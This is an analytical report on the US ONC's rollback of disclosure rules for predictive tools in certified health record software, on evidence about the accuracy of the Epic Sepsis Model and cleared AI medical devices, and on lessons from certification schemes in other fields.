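Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had significantly scaled back its proposed cuts. The proposal would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria and those on safety-enhanced design and quality management. According to Pennic, the final rule kept the basic requirements in these areas. For predictive tools, ONC still deleted the source attributes, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date.

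The estimated savings hardly changed, even though the final rule removes fewer than half as many criteria. This suggests that a few expensive requirements account for most of the savings, although ONC may also have changed its calculation. The $1.55 billion is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%. It covers the whole rule, so it isn't an estimate of what the disclosures cost.

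The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed the result. Its chair was pleased that ONC had adopted several of the association's recommendations and dropped some proposals the association had objected to. Developers evidently saw some value in parts of the programme that ONC had been ready to cut.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Three of the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duties remain in the regulations until 28 December.

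ONC's summary, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, describes resetting the programme's scope to provide what the rule itself calls "a new foundation on which to build FHIR-based API requirements in the future". News coverage went further and linked the rule to faster adoption of FHIR. ONC expects no new compliance costs for developers, so any demanding new interface requirements are still to come.

### Did anyone read the disclosures?

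ONC's main argument was that nobody seemed to use the information. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to study source attributes while caring for patients. ONC said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals.

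ONC's evidence about clinicians came from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, whose members wanted the disclosure requirement removed. The disclosures were then less than four months old. The association may still have been right about clinicians, since a nurse on a night shift seems unlikely to read about the demographic make-up of a training dataset before responding to an alert.

But the criterion required access only for "a limited set of identified users", and under ONC's guidance a hospital could restrict these functions to a smaller group that it chose. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on the subject opposed the proposal to end the disclosures, and some commenters argued that the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team might read a disclosure once, before the hospital switched the alert on. If so, counting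 how often clinicians opened it would be a poor measure of its value.

The lack of public evidence after a year doesn't show whether hospitals were using the information, because ONC would probably have found none either way. The criterion didn't require developers or hospitals to publish how often anyone opened the disclosures, and a hospital committee that read about a weak alert and decided not to activate it would have had no reason to announce its decision.

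However, supporters haven't shown that the disclosures worked. Nonalgorithmic describes the commenters' arguments but doesn't say how many committees used the information or give an example of a hospital that rejected a tool because of it. ONC forecast up to $3 billion in sepsis savings, but it now says the benefits are not being realised.

Access logs from the record software could provide better evidence. If developers kept them, they could count how many hospitals opened the disclosure for a sepsis alert before activating it. Researchers could then check whether hospitals were less likely to activate alerts with no external validation. They would need to account for differences between hospitals, since one with a large data science team is more likely both to read the disclosure and to run its own tests of the alert.

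### Cost, fairness and other regulators

Besides usage, ONC cited developers' complaints that the disclosure requirements were burdensome, held back innovation, and applied to certified record software but not to other companies selling similar tools. The complaint about unequal treatment is a strong one, because a hospital needs the same information about an alert whoever sells it. Extending the requirements to every seller would have solved the problem, but ONC conceded that its legal powers were too limited for that. Ending the requirements treats sellers equally, but it leaves hospitals without standard disclosures for any sepsis alert.

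In its proposal, ONC estimated what developers would save but left out the work that would move to hospitals. It put developers' implementation costs at zero, and the only cost it included was an estimated $284,132 for people to read the proposal. If 100 hospitals want to know what data a sepsis alert was trained on, each has to write the question, negotiate for an answer and check it, and the developer may have to answer 100 slightly different requests. A single standard disclosure could be cheaper overall, but only if enough hospitals wanted it.

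Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal nondiscrimination rule. Both are incomplete substitutes. Many of the tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule addresses unequal treatment of patients, so it may not help when an alert performs badly for everyone, for example by missing half of the septic patients in every racial group, age group and sex.

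ONC was right that it couldn't demonstrate the savings it had predicted, but its evidence doesn't show that the information was useless to hospitals. The criterion's design was a bigger problem than whether hospitals read the disclosures. Even an attentive committee could receive unchecked figures that came only from hospitals the developer had chosen, and have no way to compare them with figures for a competing alert. ONC could have required a common set of measures and external validation before deciding whether disclosure worked.

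### What hospitals have to ask for now

Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A hospital should ask for more than the old criterion required. For a sepsis alert, the contract could require sensitivity, positive predictive value and the number of alerts per 100 patients, measured at the threshold the hospital will use and in a hospital that supplied no training data. Large hospital systems will find it easier to insist on this than a small rural hospital whose record developer has few competitors.

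Monitoring also becomes the hospital's job unless the contract gives it to the developer. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse. Its example, from outside patient safety, is a pilot Medicare has been running in six states, in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so clinicians reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. The figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

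Records of overrides don't include missed cases, so the hospital also needs to review patients who developed sepsis without a warning. It can then compare the result with the sensitivity the developer disclosed. The developer may remove the disclosure after 28 December, so a hospital that uses a supplied alert should save a copy before that date.

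## Do approved predictive tools perform better?

Nobody has shown that approved predictive tools protect people better than unapproved ones. Finding out would require measuring the same outcome for both kinds of tool at comparable sites, which no published study appears to have done. Researchers could recruit 40 similar hospitals, randomly assign half to use a sepsis alert that had passed an accuracy test and half to use one that hadn't, and count sepsis deaths in both groups. Without random assignment, the comparison could mislead, because a hospital that insists on approved tools may also have more nurses.

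Researchers usually measure something easier to track than deaths. A sepsis alert can be judged on accuracy (whether it flags the patients who have sepsis), changed action (whether staff treat those patients sooner than they otherwise would) and reduced harm (whether fewer of them die or suffer lasting damage).

The closest evidence comes mainly from health care, where hospitals record what happens to each patient. A school, by contrast, can run a gun detector for years without learning whether it would detect a real gun.

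| Evidence | Type of approval | What researchers measured | Approved and unapproved tools compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a sepsis alert on hospital patients | Neither for the alert; certification for the record software around it | Accuracy | No |
| Dangerous test orders for drugs | Certification of the record software | Whether a warning appears | No, because nearly all hospitals use certified software |
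| Pooled studies of software that reads scans | Regulatory clearance | Accuracy | Yes, but on different scans |
| Recalls of AI devices | Regulatory clearance | Faults that led to a recall | No, because all the devices had clearance |
| Counts of published studies | Regulatory clearance | How many products have evidence | No |
| Trials of sepsis alerts | Neither | Changed action and some harm | No, because the trials compared an alert with usual care |

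### A weak alert inside certified software

Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It was part of certified record software, but nobody had certified its accuracy. ONC's requirement to disclose performance figures came years later.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

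| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected only 33% of the sepsis cases, although it issued alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The effect on treatment must have been smaller, because 660 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged received antibiotics in time. The other 183 did not. Staff who acted on every alert would have examined about 38 patients for each of the 183 they might have treated sooner. The study didn't measure whether earlier treatment would have saved any of them.

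Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83% for its sepsis model, but University of Michigan researchers found 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would achieve 50%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies and ignored scores that rose only after a clinician had acted.

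Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used an imprecise definition of sepsis that isn't the one that matters to patients. If Singh is right, a disclosure rule like ONC's would not have prevented the problem, because Epic could have truthfully disclosed 76–83%.

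Later work supported the concern about timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. One possible reason is that its inputs included antibiotics, so its predictions could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

The Michigan result came from one hospital, and the model did better in some others. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 47% to 83%. An AUC of 47% means the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

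### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

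| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score at which 60% are caught | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those patients count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This is a fair test of the model as Epic intends it to work, but nurses get no usable warning about the excluded patients, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all sepsis cases.

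A buyer would also learn little from a single certified threshold. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught fewer at Michigan, where it had to be 14. Each site had trained the model on its own patients, so a test of Emory's version would not have covered Michigan's.

The new version still beat the old one at every site and on every measure. The old version had AUCs of 65–84%, and only 7–14% of its alerts were correct. The comparison is strong because both versions scored the same patients, but staff could see only the new version's alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would have made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch.

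Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, without showing the scores to anyone treating patients. At one threshold the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of its alerts were correct. In less than six months it would have flagged about 42,000 of 198,494 hospital visits, and about 4,800 of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

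The model's AUC depended heavily on the definition of sepsis and on which patients were included. It was 94% under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 85% under the one used for public health surveillance. Both figures included many people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were probably easy to recognise as not septic. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the surveillance definition was only 69%. A developer could therefore truthfully report either 94% or 69% for the same model in the same hospitals.

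Certification can't explain why the second version was better, because Epic released it more than two years before ONC's disclosure requirement began. Certification also didn't remove the first version from use. By Epic's count, 95 health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Dangerous drug orders

Certified record software also warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Most of these warnings come from written rules and drug databases, so they aren't predictive tools in the usual sense. They are still useful evidence because researchers have tested this kind of certified software in thousands of hospitals after installation.

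The Leapfrog Group, an American patient-safety organisation, tests hospitals' ordering systems with invented patients and dangerous orders, such as one for a drug to which the patient is allergic. Experts based almost all the orders on real incidents that injured or killed someone. A clinician enters each order into the hospital's live system and records whether a warning appears. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems warn about too many of them.

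*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed safety test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, the systems caught 98% of the allergy errors but only 33% of the drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals took the test voluntarily, so the average for all hospitals may have been lower.

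ONC's certification programme began in 2010, but the rise in scores is weak evidence that it worked. The number of participating hospitals grew from 157 to 1,812, so the later average covers a very different group. Hospitals could also repeat the test and correct the faults it revealed. By the end, almost every hospital used certified software, so researchers had no uncertified group for comparison.

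The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading vendor groups included at least one hospital with a perfect score. Hospitals with the same certified product could therefore have very different levels of protection.

In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) traced much of this variation to how hospitals set up the software. They tested Medi-Span, a drug database that produces warnings inside record systems, with every warning switched on and compared the results with those from hospitals' own configurations.

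| | With every warning on | Average in hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |
| Drugs unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drugs given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24.2% to 100% in 2018. The vendor of the record software explained about 0.1% of the variation after the researchers accounted for hospital characteristics such as size and ownership. ONC's certification didn't cover local configuration because testing every hospital's version would have been impractical.

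The comparison has some weaknesses. Two of the five authors worked for Medi-Span's maker, which benefits if readers blame hospitals for low scores. The 94% comes from one version of the test. A hospital may have good reason to switch off some warnings, because doctors who see too many tend to ignore them. But settings that let through nearly one in five potentially fatal orders are hard to defend.

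More recent scores average about 75%, though Leapfrog changed the test in 2020. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point increase in score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. This correlation may not be causal, since hospitals that configure their warnings carefully may also prevent injuries in other ways.

### Scan readers with and without clearance

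The closest available evidence to a direct comparison concerns software that detects bleeding in brain scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 51 studies and separated tools with FDA approval from those without. The approved tools had a sensitivity of 90.7% and the others 95.5%, with specificity at about 96% for both. If these figures are taken at face value, the approved tools would miss 93 of every 1,000 bleeds and the unapproved tools 45.

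But researchers tested the two groups on different scans. They used private hospital collections for all the approved tools, while many of the other studies used public data, mostly from a single competition. Alexopoulos and colleagues also warn that their figures use the best-performing model from each study, which may inflate the results. A university team that tries ten models and publishes the best has an advantage over a company whose product is already fixed.

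Software that finds fractures on CT scans shows how much the test data can matter. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026) identified commercial products from registers of tools with FDA authorisation or a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

| Fracture tools | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 77% | 93% |
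| Not commercial | 88% | 92% |
| Tested on outside data | 85% | 92% |
| Tested on the developers' own data | 94% | 91% |

All the commercial tools were tested on outside data, whereas some of the others were tested on scans from the hospital that had developed them. This difference alone could account for much of the 11-point gap in sensitivity. Most studies of the commercial tools also involved spine fractures, which were the hardest type for the software to detect.

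These results give a buyer no reason to assume that an approved tool is more accurate, though they don't show that approval makes tools worse. The next step is to run approved and unapproved tools on the same scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* compares three brain-bleed detectors on the same scans at their factory settings, but all three had FDA clearance and a CE mark. Adding an unapproved detector to such a study would be fairly easy, and would be a much better way to compare accuracy than pooling different studies.

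### Recalls

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. If this lets weak devices through, some should later be recalled.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

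A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. It found a similar pattern but drew a much less certain conclusion about the cause.

| Clinical study reported? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

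When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the difference shrank. For one typical kind of device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The ranges around these estimates were roughly 1–13% and 2–17%, so the data are compatible with no difference. Whether the device included hardware seemed to matter more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, but only 2.1% of standalone software.

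Recalls are also an incomplete measure of how well a tool predicts. A detector that misses one bleed in ten may never be recalled if its maker said it would miss that many. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. This might be partly because popular products have more users to notice their faults. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly could be responsible, but they didn't test either explanation.

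The link between missing studies and recalls is a good enough reason for a hospital to ask for the clinical study before it buys. But it can't be used to judge whether clearance improves safety, because both datasets include only authorised devices.

### How much evidence approved products have

European rules require makers of medical devices to have clinical evidence, but the evidence they submit for a CE mark isn't public, so buyers have to rely on published research. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked radiology products and compared the results with an earlier count.

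| | 2020 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products examined | 100 | 173 |
| At least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Evidence of effects beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |

Effects beyond accuracy include better diagnoses by radiologists, changes in treatment, patient outcomes and costs, so a product could be in the 31% without any evidence that it had reduced harm. Vendors had some involvement in more than half of the newer papers. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so many had been on sale before anyone published a study of them.

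For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the US FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 to registered trials. Only three of the devices had been evaluated mainly on outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

The title overstates what the method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries of the devices, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. Their automated search for publications would also have missed papers that didn't name the device. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most cleared devices have no public evidence of reducing harm.

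### Do predictive alerts save lives?

Some alerts change what staff do. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes a randomised trial of 598 septic patients in one emergency department. For about half of them, the record system displayed a sepsis warning and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, the median patient spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the alert group, compared with 22.5 in the other.

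This is the best evidence here that an alert can reduce harm. But the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's notification together, so a hospital that buys only the warning may get a smaller benefit.

A second trial, in a Thai hospital, assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. For fracture software, Husarek and colleagues found just one study of clinical impact, in which doctors diagnosed broken necks 16 minutes sooner. Neither result shows that patients recovered better.

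The sepsis trials were too small to settle whether alerts prevent deaths. About 10% of the septic patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If an alert cut that to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The emergency department trial had about 300 in each.

Two larger studies without random assignment did report effects on deaths. In one, an early-warning system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 septic patients it had flagged before they received antibiotics. The analysis depended on how clinicians responded to the alert. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, or when a patient's symptoms are obvious, and either could affect survival. The researchers can adjust only for differences they have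 recorded.

None of these trials compared an approved alert with an unapproved one. They can show that a particular alert, used in a particular way, helps patients. That is more useful to a hospital than knowing whether the alert is approved. A hospital should still check whether it would use the alert in the same way, including who receives the warning and what they do next.

### The tools that never reached the market

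Defenders of approval can fairly reply to much of this evidence that the worst tools may never have reached the market, so studies of products on sale would not include them. Suppose ten companies apply for clearance for brain-bleed detectors, six of which catch 90% of bleeds and four only 60%. If the regulator rejects the weaker four, average sensitivity among the products on sale is 90% instead of 78%. Researchers who then compared the six approved detectors with university prototypes that catch 95% would wrongly conclude that approval had done no good.

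The prospect of review could have a similar effect if it persuades a company to improve or abandon a weak detector. But selection can also favor weak tools when their makers have the most to gain from a certificate. The studies of cleared devices can't show which effect is larger. A regulator could help by giving researchers access to rejected tools, under confidentiality if necessary, for testing on the same scans as the approved ones.

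The strength of the reply also depends on how demanding a test the tool has to pass. The reply is plausible for devices the FDA reviews, because the FDA can refuse to clear them, but not for sepsis alerts inside certified record software, because those alerts never had to reach a minimum accuracy.

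## What other certification schemes show about selection and incentives

In several fields outside health care, researchers have compared certified suppliers with uncertified ones. Certified suppliers might do better because good suppliers are more likely to apply (selection), or because preparing for the assessment leads them to improve how they work. Or the certificate might only be a signal that persuades buyers, so certified suppliers sell more without being any better.

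Selection alone can produce a large gap in injuries between certified and uncertified factories. Suppose 50 of 100 factories are careful and have two injuries a year each, while the other 50 are careless and have six. Careful factories already do most of what the certifier asks for, so more of them apply.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful factories (2 injuries each) | 40 | 10 |
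| Careless factories (6 injuries each) | 10 | 40 |
| Average injuries per factory | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The certified factories have 46% fewer injuries than the uncertified ones, even though certification prevented no injuries. If certification did prevent a fifth of the injuries at certified factories, their average would fall to 2.24, and selection would still account for about four-fifths of the gap.

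A buyer choosing a new supplier may not care about the reason, because a certified factory is safer either way. But a buyer who tells an existing supplier to get certified gains nothing from selection. The same is true if a law requires every factory to be certified. Certified factories would then average four injuries, and the certificate would no longer help anyone find a careful factory.

### Safety certificates and injuries

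OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. It required certain processes but set no maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data on individual US workplaces from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found a selection effect, in which workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified.

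To estimate improvement, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7.2 a year at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at the matched ones, the estimated effect of certification would be a 20% reduction, from 9 to 7.2. Their actual estimates were a 20% reduction for all injuries and illnesses and a 24% reduction for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

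BSI, a certifier, says the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and calls the result conclusive proof. The result is good evidence but not conclusive, because a factory might hire a safety-conscious manager who both applies for the certificate and replaces the old presses. Matching on past records can't separate the effect of the new presses from the effect of the certificate. Selection could also make certified workplaces look less safe in places where the most dangerous industries face the most pressure to certify.

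A comparison without earlier data is much weaker evidence. *Enhancing OSH Performance* reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths at organisations certified to ISO 45001, using data from 100 organisations. The hypothetical factories above would show the same pattern even if certification had no effect.

ISO 9001 is a standard for managing quality, so any effect on safety would be a side effect. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. According to the abstract, surviving adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

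Some of the growth in sales could come from signalling, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. The comparison of survivors may also understate what adopters gained, because if more of the weak non-adopters closed, those that remained were unusually strong.

These results don't carry over easily to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The injuries in both studies happened to the certified company's own staff, on premises it controlled. When a sepsis tool misses a patient, the harm happens in a hospital the developer doesn't run. A developer could manage its own work much better after certification and still have little effect on whether a nurse responds to an alert.

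### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, a private American organisation, certified websites for their privacy practices and let them display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

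| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, a pattern economists call adverse selection. The pattern persisted when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

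TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both TRUSTe's claims and Edelman's findings could be true. If 8% of applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe's process cut that share to 5.4%, the process would have improved the sites, but a visitor would still have been safer on a site without the seal.

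A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't test for what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood its users with messages and still comply. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of safety.

The evidence that stricter checks worked better is weak. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint-handling record. Its certified sites did better than average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds after controlling for site complexity, yet the estimate for sites with forms or downloads points the other way, though it isn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

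TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It fits the idea that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which then made it worth buying for sites that needed a better reputation.

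### Changing who pays the auditor

If certifiers are lenient because their clients pay them, changing who pays should change what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit and normally choose and pay their own auditors.

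Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. When independent engineers took the same measurements at the same factories, they found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

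The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None until late in the second year | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
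| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000–52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer factories as compliant under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole change.

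The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few extreme factories influenced the average, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

Factories probably responded because the regulator punished the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits.

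Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system began receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, central payment wouldn't help much if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor can't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

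### Vague certificates for building products

After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, a public inquiry concluded that manufacturers of building products had manipulated tests. It also found that two certification bodies had failed to ensure that their certificates were accurate and backed by test evidence. MHCLG's *Third-party certification schemes for construction products in the United Kingdom* (2026), a study for the UK housing ministry, identified 55 voluntary schemes now on the market and compared 11 in detail without naming them.

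| What a buyer might want to know | What the researchers found in the 11 schemes |
|---|---|
| How long is the certificate valid? | One to ten years; only four schemes print an expiry date |
| What were the test results? | Three schemes name the test standard but give no results, and none attaches the test report |
| Does anyone check the product later? | Ten schemes give some information, but in inconsistent terms |
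| Is the scheme accredited? | All the certifiers have accreditation, but it covers only six of the schemes |

Some certificates state that a product "can contribute to satisfying" a legal requirement. The caution is reasonable because cladding can't comply with building regulations on its own, since its fire safety depends on the rest of the wall. Similarly, a sepsis alert can't save a patient on its own. But a certifier can be cautious and still be specific, for instance by stating which cladding it tested, on which wall, and with what result.

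Buyers can't always get missing information by asking for it. One certifier declined to provide information about its scheme and said it wasn't public, although ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to make such information available on request. Another scheme's certificate referred to a separate document with key product information, but the researchers couldn't get it even from the manufacturer.

MHCLG concluded that a scheme's rigour depends more on the certifier's processes, governance and commercial position than on ISO standards. The research didn't include product testing, so it doesn't establish how many certified products are unsafe. But poor information makes selection worse, because a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a demanding certificate if buyers can't tell it from an easy one. Certification prices range from under £5,000 to more than £100,000 per product.

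### The certifiers' reply

Certifiers can fairly reply that a scheme can still have value when its clients pay for it. Employers normally paid for their own OHSAS 18001 certificates, and injuries still appear to have fallen. A certifier also has a reputation to protect, an accreditor reviews its work, and its surveillance visits can catch a client whose standards slip after passing.

Reputation is the weakest of these protections for predictive tools because it helps only if buyers find out about a certifier's mistakes. People notice when a certified crane collapses, but a septic patient who never triggered an alert may look like any other patient who got worse. A certifier can also profit from a reputation for leniency, as in Gujarat, where lenient auditors could expect more work from factories.

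Accreditation helps, but how much depends on what the accreditor examines. Gujarat's regulator certified the auditors, renewed their certification every two years and could remove them for false reports. Auditors couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. False readings were still common, because hardly anyone repeated the measurements. An accreditor that reviews only a certifier's files could miss invented results in the same way.

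Surveillance is the best part of the reply, if someone measures the product again. The repeat measurements in Gujarat checked the auditors as well as the factories, which few certification schemes attempt.

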